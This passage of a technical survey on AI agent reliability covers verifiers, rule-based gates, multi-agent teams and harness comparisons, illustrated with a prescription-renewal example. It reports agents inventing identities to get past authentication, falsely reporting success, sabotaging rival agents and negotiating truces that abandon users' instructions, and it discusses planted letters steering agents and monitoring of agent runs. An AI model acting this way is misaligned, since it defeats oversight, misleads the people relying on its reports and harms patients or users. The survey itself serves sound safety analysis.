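| Bad proposals that result from a shared misreading | Accepted proposals that are right | Proposals sent back |
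|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 27.0% |
| Half | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| All | 78.3% | 8.0% |

If the two copies share every misreading, the results are worse than with no verifier, because the verifier still rejects some good proposals. The share of proposals sent back also falls as the verifier gets worse, so a surgery that tracked only rejections might conclude that its agent was improving.

A comparison by He and colleagues suggests that this is a practical problem. In one of their baselines, NeMo Guardrails, a language model judges each action before it runs, and this judge used the same underlying model as the agent. Across the four models, agents committed 93 violations on the airline tasks without the judge and 82 with it. Opus 4.6 committed 11 either way. The comparison doesn't separate shared mistakes from other weaknesses in the judge, but the judge caught far fewer than 95% of violations.

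A model that checks its own work can also reject correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on map-colouring puzzles when it criticised its own solutions than when it kept its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones. Using a different company's model as the checker helps only partly, since the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* often failed on the same variant of a question. A program that reads the laboratory's database is more independent, because it can't repeat a model's misreading of a scanned letter.

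Language-model verifiers remain useful where nobody can write a formal rule. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) argues that a model criticising household robots' plans in ordinary language can catch most errors without formal methods. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gets finer distinctions from a model by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of taking the single score it writes. The whole system had a success rate of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, but the surgery would need to know how often the verifier accepts a harmful order.

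Another approach is to have a language model translate the plan for a formal checker. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a checker that labels each plan valid, invalid or unknown, and warns that counting unknown plans as valid can make the system look more reliable than it is. The surgery should treat "unknown" as a rejection. It should also have someone check the translation, because a model that misreads the request can make the same mistake in both the plan and the translation.

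### Blocking actions at run time

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced a way to enforce rules on an agent both while it learns and once it is in use. Software computes a shield from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

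The shield has to look ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge, so a rule that only forbids driving over the edge would act too late. The software therefore finds the set $W$ of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. In state $s$, the shield allows only the actions

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every state that can follow } (s,a) \text{ is in } W\}$$

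A shield gives a strong guarantee without anyone having to understand the learned policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that building a rule into the policy requires a new policy whenever the rule changes, whereas a shield treats the policy as a black box. But the guarantee holds only if the shield's simplified model of the environment includes everything that might happen there. Engineers can write such a model more easily for a car's braking distance than for a patient or the open web.

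Rules for language-model agents therefore usually look only one or a few steps ahead. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. At the surgery, the trigger could be a call to `write_order`, the condition a missing kidney result, and the response to stop the call and message a clinician. Such a rule checks the action itself. By contrast, a text classifier's verdict depends on the surrounding text, even for a command to delete every file, which is irreversible in any context (*AgentTrust*, 2026).

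Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote and tested four rule-based "gates" for an airline booking system whose tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Each gate is a short function that reads a proposed tool call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. Without the gates, 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

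The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs on the same tasks produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, because the gate checks the booking record and does not use the customer's story.

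The gates varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage gate was right only 2 of the 42 times it did. Gates also did not help in a shop whose tools already enforced the policy. Even a correct block doesn't give the agent a way to finish its task. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs.

A blocked agent may also look for a way around the rule. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Models invented user identities to get past authentication checks, or found other unsafe routes after a block. If the prescription agent had a tool for entering laboratory results, it could satisfy the kidney rule by recording a made-up normal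 result. The rule protects patients only if the agent can't change the data the rule relies on.

### A harmful order that breaks no rule

A guarantee covers only the rule as written and the state available to the checker. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines its guarantees relative to a fixed set of conditions and says that they don't amount to safety in general.

Suppose the surgery's checker requires a normal kidney result from the past year, no drug interactions and a dose within the permitted range. A patient has a normal result in March. In November, a hospital treats her for sudden kidney failure and sends the surgery a genuine scanned letter saying to stop her metformin. The agent misreads the letter and proposes a renewal at her usual dose. The March result is recent enough, none of her other drugs interacts with metformin, and the dose is within range. The checker accepts the order,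 as its rules require, and the patient receives a drug that could seriously harm her.

The checker worked correctly, and a formal proof that the agent always obeys its rules would still be valid. But the surgery's rules don't mention recent hospital treatment, and the checker reads coded fields, not scanned letters. A rule about kidney failure would help only if someone had entered the diagnosis in a coded field.

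General-purpose rules leave larger gaps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested a small default set of AgentSpec rules that block destructive deletions, sending data out and access to system files. The paper studied other kinds of failure, such as an agent gradually changing its goal or acting against the evidence, which can happen through a series of permitted actions.

### A rule-based agent that consults a language model

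A hybrid can also put the rules in charge and use a language model as a source of suggestions. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, write this arrangement as

$$y = g_{\text{symbolic}}\big(x, f_{\text{neural}}(z)\big)$$

In one hybrid design, the symbolic part queries a neural network, combines the answer with information it already has, and produces a decision. In AlphaGo, for example, a search procedure directs play and a neural network evaluates positions.

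An impasse is a natural time for a Soar agent to consult a language model. When the surgery's agent has no rule for a missing kidney test, it could ask the model for several suggestions, discard any that need a tool it lacks or contradict its existing rules, and ask a clinician to approve one of the rest. The approved suggestion could then become a permanent rule.

*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2023) tested a system of this kind, called STARS, on a simulated robot learning new tasks. The agent retrieved several answers from a language model and evaluated them before using any. It completed 77% to 94% of tasks without human help, and 100% when a person could indicate a preference. The person's work was also easier, because the agent had already screened the suggestions and mostly needed a yes or no. These results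 come from a few tasks and an old model, but they show one way to reduce the work of writing rules without giving a language model control of the agent.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes a similar design for a kitchen robot. Its Soar agent would check a language model's replies against its knowledge of that kitchen, and could ask the cook to confirm a new fact. Lindes and Skiker tested only separate language skills, not the complete robot. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (Zhu and Simmons, 2024), an agent that took its initial knowledge from a language model performed kitchen tasks more efficiently than one that relied on a language model throughout.

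The agent can reject only suggestions that conflict with its stored knowledge. If the language model suggests treating patients under 40 as having healthy kidneys, and no existing rule contradicts this, the agent may adopt it. A clinician would then have to spot the mistake when reviewing the proposed rule.

Suggestions also need to be in a form that the agent can check. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that most systems using language models for planning produce plans as ordinary text, which is difficult to verify. Some designs let the model make decisions instead of only suggesting them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, in which a language model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions. People can still read those beliefs and intentions, but no written rule determines how the agent arrives at them.

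### A slow planner above a fast controller

A robot that is about to hit someone can't wait for a language model to finish reasoning, so robot designers often use two layers. Nowaczyk describes a fast layer that turns sensor readings directly into actions, and a slower layer that sets goals and limits and revises the plan. The fast layer doesn't look far ahead, and the slower layer's plan may be out of date by the time the robot acts.

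*From Language to Action* tested such a design on a simulated robot with an arm and a wheeled base. The language model receives a written description of nearby objects and calls tools such as "Move-To" and "Grab". When the model names a destination, ordinary navigation software finds a route and drives the robot there. The tool then reports success or a reason for failure, and the model decides what to do next. One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves, and the other was to swap two objects.

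The agents could complete structured tasks and adapt their plans, but some wrongly reported success or refused to carry out the steps of a sequence. The false reports occurred partly because each tool checks its own action, so "Place" fails if the shelf is already full, but only the language model tracks whether all three objects are in the cupboard. The agent also saves its report of each task for later use, so a false report could mislead it next time. A separate program that inspects the cupboard before the agent saves its report would prevent this.

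A reliable fast layer doesn't make the plan safe either. Software that avoids collisions would still let a robot put a metal pan in a microwave. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives a model the rules for reaching a goal but hides a list of dangerous conditions from it. It then measures the share of plans that reach the goal, $F$, and the share that reach it without triggering a danger, $S$, so $S/F$ is the share of workable plans that are safe. If 90% of a robot's plans work but only 45% both work and are safe, half of its working plans are dangerous.

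Nowaczyk attributes most failures of layered systems to poor coordination, such as unclear authority or missing rules for handing over control. For example, the fast layer may stop a robot because somebody is standing in a doorway, while the slow layer keeps sending it commands to go through. Without a rule for this conflict, the robot may keep starting and stopping until the person moves. One solution is to let the fast layer stop the robot at any time but allow only the slow layer to restart it, after checking the doorway again.

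### The case against hybrids

Every connection between a model and a set of rules needs maintenance. If the laboratory renames a field, the kidney rule may find no results and block every order. If the rule crashes, the harness has to either allow the order or stop it. When one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the call is allowed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may suit changing a seat on a flight, but for prescriptions the surgery should stop the order and alert someone.

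Another objection is that nobody can write a complete set of rules. When He and colleagues audited their results, they found that some rules were wrong and others were missing. According to *AutoSpec* (2026), strict handwritten rules block harmless actions, while loose ones miss new dangers. The paper proposes revising the rules based on people's decisions to approve or reject individual actions. This could improve the surgery's rules over time, but a reviewer who approves bad orders would make them worse.

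Unclear authority is a problem for office agents as well as robots. Suppose a kidney specialist wants a patient to continue taking metformin although the last test is 13 months old, and the rule blocks the order. If the agent can override the rule whenever it finds a good reason, an attacker can plant a letter that persuades it to. If nobody can override the rule, the patient may go without the drug. The surgery has to name a person who can make exceptions and give that person an override the agent can't use.

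These objections are strongest against attempts to formalise everything an agent does. The surgery needs few rules for searches or badly worded drafts because it can undo them, but it can't reliably undo an order once the patient has taken the tablets. Rules for actions that can't reliably be undone can be few and need little time or computation. Reddy and colleagues' gates make no calls to a language model, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that checking a rule of this kind takes milliseconds. Even the much larger rule sets for Soteria, with 24 to 41 rules each, took only a few hours per benchmark to write and check.

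A narrow rule can also help with information that software can't interpret reliably. The surgery could block any renewal if a hospital letter has arrived since a clinician last reviewed the patient's record. The checker would only have to compare two dates, without understanding the letter. This rule would have stopped the order for the patient with kidney failure. It would also stop the tampered letter from causing an order before a clinician had seen it, although the clinician would have to read many harmless letters too.

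## Dividing the work among several agents

Developers can also split a task among several agents, each with its own history, tools and model calls. The team can search faster than one agent and check its own work, but it may spend much of its effort on coordination. How well this works depends largely on whether the task divides into separate parts and whether there is a reliable check on each part before the team combines them.

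### Four ways to connect agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four topologies, or patterns of who can send messages to whom. Independent agents work without contact, and a final step collects their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the task, sends the parts to workers and combines their reports, sometimes over several rounds. Agents in a decentralised team all message one another and debate until they agree. A mixed team has a lead, but some workers can also message each other directly.

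A lead agent with $n$ workers needs $n$ lines of communication, whereas $n$ agents that all talk to each other need $n(n-1)/2$. That is 10 lines for five agents and 499,500 for a thousand, so very large teams need a lead, a shared database or both.

### What a team gains and loses

The simplest gain is speed. If the surgery has 300 renewals waiting, it can run 30 copies of its agent on ten requests each, and the copies never need to communicate.

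Separate histories can also save money. The 100-step run in the earlier example read 5.15 million tokens, whereas ten agents taking ten steps each would read 650,000 in total, provided none needs the others' findings.

Agents can also search in different places. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. But the solo agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so together the methods found more than either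 did alone.

Finally, agents can check each other. If five agents each get 5% of renewals wrong and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

The main loss from dividing the work is context. Suppose the surgery gives each renewal to a centralised team, in which one worker reads the laboratory page, another reads the letters, and the lead decides. The laboratory worker finds no kidney test and reports "no abnormal results". The report is accurate, but it gives the lead no reason to ask whether the patient was tested. A single agent would at least have had the empty page in its history.

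A team's record is also split across several logs. If the planted letter results in a double dose, the lead's log may show only that a worker recommended a higher dose. An investigator would have to find the letter in the worker's log and work out which message let it influence the lead.

### A controlled comparison of 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and all four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks, and eight on the other two because one model was no longer available. This gave 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark.

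The researchers gave every architecture the same tools, task prompts and total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. Teams still needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Independent teams had the lowest overhead and mixed teams the highest.

The table shows the average success of a single agent and the relative change when a team did the work:

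| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

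The largest relative gain was 80.8%, from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks completed. The largest relative loss was 70.0%, from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but results differed widely between tasks.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and the lead agent needs only their conclusions. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent crafts a stone wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up a recipe takes one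 step and every agent could see the inventory.

The independent teams' poor results partly reflect how Kim and colleagues built them. To measure the effect of parallel work alone, the researchers had the final step join the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. A team that voted might have done better. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

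### The 45% threshold and the limits of prediction

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results and concluded that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which the researchers convert to about 45%. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while the cost of coordination remains.

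The threshold is only a rough guide. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. Two benchmarks also don't fit it. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already completed 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent completed only 34.4%.

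The model's cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination therefore add little to the predictions.

Choosing between architectures is easier than predicting scores. The model picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model based only on capability. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so this rate may not hold for a new kind of task, such as renewing prescriptions. The surgery would do better to test a single agent first. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) likewise recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

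### How errors multiply in a team

A simple calculation shows why a lead that checks its workers can be valuable. Suppose each of $n$ agents does a different part of a task, each fails independently with probability $p$, and one bad part ruins the result. The whole task then fails with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

This is the earlier formula for long tasks, with agents in place of steps. If a lead catches and repairs a share $d$ of the errors, each agent's failure rate falls from $p$ to $p(1-d)$. With five agents that each fail 5% of the time, the task fails 22.6% of the time without a lead and 4.9% of the time with a lead that catches and repairs 80% of errors.

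The lead can also make mistakes. If it spoils 5% of the results while combining them, the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 9.7%. If it shares some of its workers' misreadings, as in the earlier verifier calculation, it will catch fewer errors. If it catches only 40% of errors but adds none of its own, the failure rate is 14.1%.

In this model, a team can never fail more than $n$ times as often as one of its members. Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for mixed and 4.4 for centralised ones. Their teams had at most four agents, but these figures can exceed four because they measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. The researchers estimated that extra work from the tokens in each run's record.

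They also report a ratio of failure rates of only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, so it would be wrong to say that independent teams fail 17 times as often.

The difference in error amplification, 17.2 versus 4.4, is consistent with the idea that a lead agent stops errors from spreading, but it doesn't establish that this improves results. Error amplification had no significant relationship with success once the statistical model controlled for the other measures.

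### Teams that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

Much larger teams of agents have succeeded on a much longer task. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had long wanted a version in which a computer could check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced such a proof. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with occasional direction from one researcher. The proof contains 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

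The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic's Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each theorem to the smaller ones its proof depends on. An agent can look up in the graph which theorems are ready to prove, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the state of the project from other agents' messages. Theorem statements and proofs are in separate files, so many agents can work without overwriting each other's files.

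In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The agents had only general tools, such as a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes, and worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

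The second team had a considerable head start because it received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 results already proved in the first run. It also used a newer model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more agents.

Both runs are consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings. A long proof divides into thousands of parts that agents can work on at once, much like the financial analysis. Kim and colleagues also kept the total number of steps constant, so their comparison leaves out the time a team saves. If all 1,000 agents were busy for 28.7 hours, one agent working at the same pace would have needed more than three years. Anthropic didn't test whether a single agent could produce the proof with fewer tokens.

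The agents in the second run wrote roughly two billion tokens, which would take a person more than ten years of nonstop reading, so nobody could have followed the run by reading its logs. Anthropic instead gave each agent an isolated machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions later.

### What the proof checker contributed

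The checker, Lean, prevented errors from accumulating. If each theorem had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance of at least one mistake among the 29,511 theorems in the finished proof would have been about 95%. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, which brings $d$ in the formula above close to 1 for errors of logic, so a failed attempt wastes tokens but can't damage the result.

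The checker also reduced the loss of context, because an agent that needs a theorem can use its exact statement without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it. Few reports in other kinds of work are as short and precise; "no abnormal results", for example, is short but imprecise.

Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but it does not check whether the statement being proved is useful, and an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement first. These reviews saved effort by catching several false statements early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement because it had argued a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to write a proof.

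Even this guarantee needed further checks. Prove2Me tested each proof separately and assumed that the theorems used in it were true, so two theorems could have passed by relying on each other. A recheck of the whole collection had to rule this out. Another program confirmed that the final theorem was what mathematicians mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, also compiled the proof and ran that program himself, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

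The checker can also contain bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug in Lean that let an invalid proof of the theorem pass, and Lean's developers have since written a fix. Anthropic had reduced its dependence on any one program by using two independent external checkers.

The surgery has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because an order can pass all the surgery's rules and still harm the patient. Using a thousand agents could speed up renewals, but it would also let mistakes reach patients faster.

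### How agent teams fail without such a checker

Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. No program can check whether a game is good, and all the results were poor, with confusing controls and unplayable speeds. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

The teams failed in different ways. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steepest for the two oldest models.

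Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another test, agents that shared a limited job queue flooded it with repeated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's behaviour might have been harmless if that agent had been working alone.

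A third experiment tested whether groups use what their members know. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic's explanation is that groups settle on what everyone already knows, and members withhold their own information or don't press it.

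The surgery's team could fail in the same way. Every worker might have information that the patient has taken metformin for years without trouble, while only the one reading letters has information about her recent kidney failure. If the surgery requires that worker to answer a fixed question about hospital treatment, the kidney failure is less likely to be overlooked in a general discussion.

The most alarming failures occurred when agents had incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's work. Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet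 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, so more capable models were not always gentler.

Agents with conflicting instructions could reach a truce without involving people in the decision. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions under the rules the agents had negotiated. A doctors' surgery might create a similar conflict if it told one agent to clear prescription renewals and another to reduce unnecessary prescriptions. If neither agent can cancel the other's work or change its access, the surgery can send their disagreements to a clinician.

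## Controlled comparisons of architecture and model

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's architecture matters. Nowaczyk argues that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", so even an excellent model will behave inconsistently unless the system around it separates responsibilities, checks tool calls and supervises the run. Others argue that capable models will manage their own memory and recover from their own mistakes, which would make the architecture matter less with each new model.

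Nowaczyk's claim is partly true by definition, because he counts auditability, contained failures and human override as parts of reliability. No model can provide these on its own. If the surgery wants a clinician to be able to stop an order, somebody has to build that control. Testing whether architecture also makes an agent succeed more often requires experiments that keep the model fixed and change the architecture around it.

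### Separating the model from the harness

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ into five parts:

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over everything tested, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model lies above or below that average, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is how much better or worse this model and harness perform together than their separate effects predict, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the random variation in a single run. A leaderboard with one score per model combines all these terms. Even the careful study by Rabanser and colleagues cannot separate $\alpha_m$ from $\gamma_{mh}$, because it used one harness per benchmark.

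Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the harness's importance in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice between closely matched models. A model receives only the text the harness gives it and keeps nothing between calls, so its recovery from errors depends on what the harness feeds back.

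One study tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks, with two runs of each combination. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. But the researchers had picked models with similar scores, and they deliberately left retries, checks and any compression of the history out of the weakest harness. The three models' scores differ by 9, 5 and 1.5 points between the two better harnesses, which is much closer to the effect of changing the model.

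Zhang and colleagues reply to the objection that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. This growth shows that developers keep adding to harnesses, but not that the models need the additions. Liu and Han cite a study that kept the model fixed across 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled.

### Three designs on the same questions

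*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares different ways of deciding an agent's next step. It tests five models on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts per question. One design is a plain ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater design, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts with tools, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions. In the planner-then-executor design, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

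On the harder of the two levels, the gap between a model's best and worst design was:

| Model | All attempts | Without attempts affected by a software bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater design, a 28-point gap. The bug crashed some attempts when Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error, mostly in the two structured designs. Counting those crashes as wrong answers understates what the designs can do, but leaving them out may overstate it, since questions that involve web pages that cause errors are probably harder than average.

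Starace registered his predictions in advance, and two failed. He expected stronger models to depend less on the design. Excluding the affected attempts, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier level, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, Opus had the largest gap of all. He also expected planner-then-executor agents to have an advantage on questions with attached documents. This happened in only one of ten comparisons, and the advantage disappeared when the affected attempts were excluded. The test was weak because only 16 questions had documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct.

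The structured designs recovered from errors more often. In attempts on the harder level where a tool call failed, ReAct still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. A rater may catch an error, and a written plan may still be usable after a failed step, but Starace didn't test either explanation. ReAct also averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor, so its attempts may have contained more errors to recover from.

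The designs also had different tools. The ReAct agent had to operate a web browser and had no text editor, whereas the other two had a search tool and an editor, so the browser may explain some of ReAct's deficit. Comparing the two structured designs avoids this problem. On the harder level, Gemini still scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. But Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions with planner-then-executor, about 23 points below its best design.

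Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to his original plan. A model that cannot reason at length before it acts may gain more from a planning stage, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, design and level were incomplete, mainly because of the bug.

### Swapping the harness or running it again

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness affects the results more than repeating the same test does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on software repair tasks, then reran every model with nothing changed. The model chooses each step in all three harnesses, so the comparison is between tools, instructions and ways of handling the history. mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell and never compresses the history, while the other two have specialised file tools and long instructions, and summarise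 the history automatically.

No harness led consistently. These are the numbers of tasks that four of the models completed out of the 45 hardest, with reruns separated by commas:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |

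For the median pair of runs, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, a change of harness also changed 13%, and a change of model changed 26%. The same model also tended to edit the same files regardless of the harness.

On a larger set of 445 tasks, which can reveal smaller differences, Liu and Han ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve pairwise comparisons of harnesses. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by less than 2 points. Results from a single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but no difference was significant when the two runs were combined.

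Some effects were real but specific to one pairing of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set. The likely reason is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply exceeds the length limit, and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended on such a reply, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

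One of their side experiments tested the effect of turning reasoning off, as Starace did. This lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it slightly in the other two harnesses. Turning reasoning off can therefore change how the harnesses compare.

### Medical and office work

An agent repairing software gets unusually good feedback because it can run the program and see whether it works. The tasks in *MedicalHarness* are closer to those of a doctor's surgery, such as calculating risk scores from a patient's record, finding a fact in a long history, screening patients for trials and resolving insurance denials in a browser. Five open models attempted 107 tasks in five harnesses, three times each.

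Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%. The harness mattered most for finding facts in long histories, where it and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. One harness was clearly best in only two of the 20 comparisons, and both times it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

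The harnesses differed more in whether the agent answered at all than in how good its answers were. In the calculation and fact-finding tasks, answer rates differed by up to 54 points between harnesses running the same model. On questions that the model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. This suggests that the surgery should count requests that end with neither an order nor a message to a clinician, as well as wrong orders.

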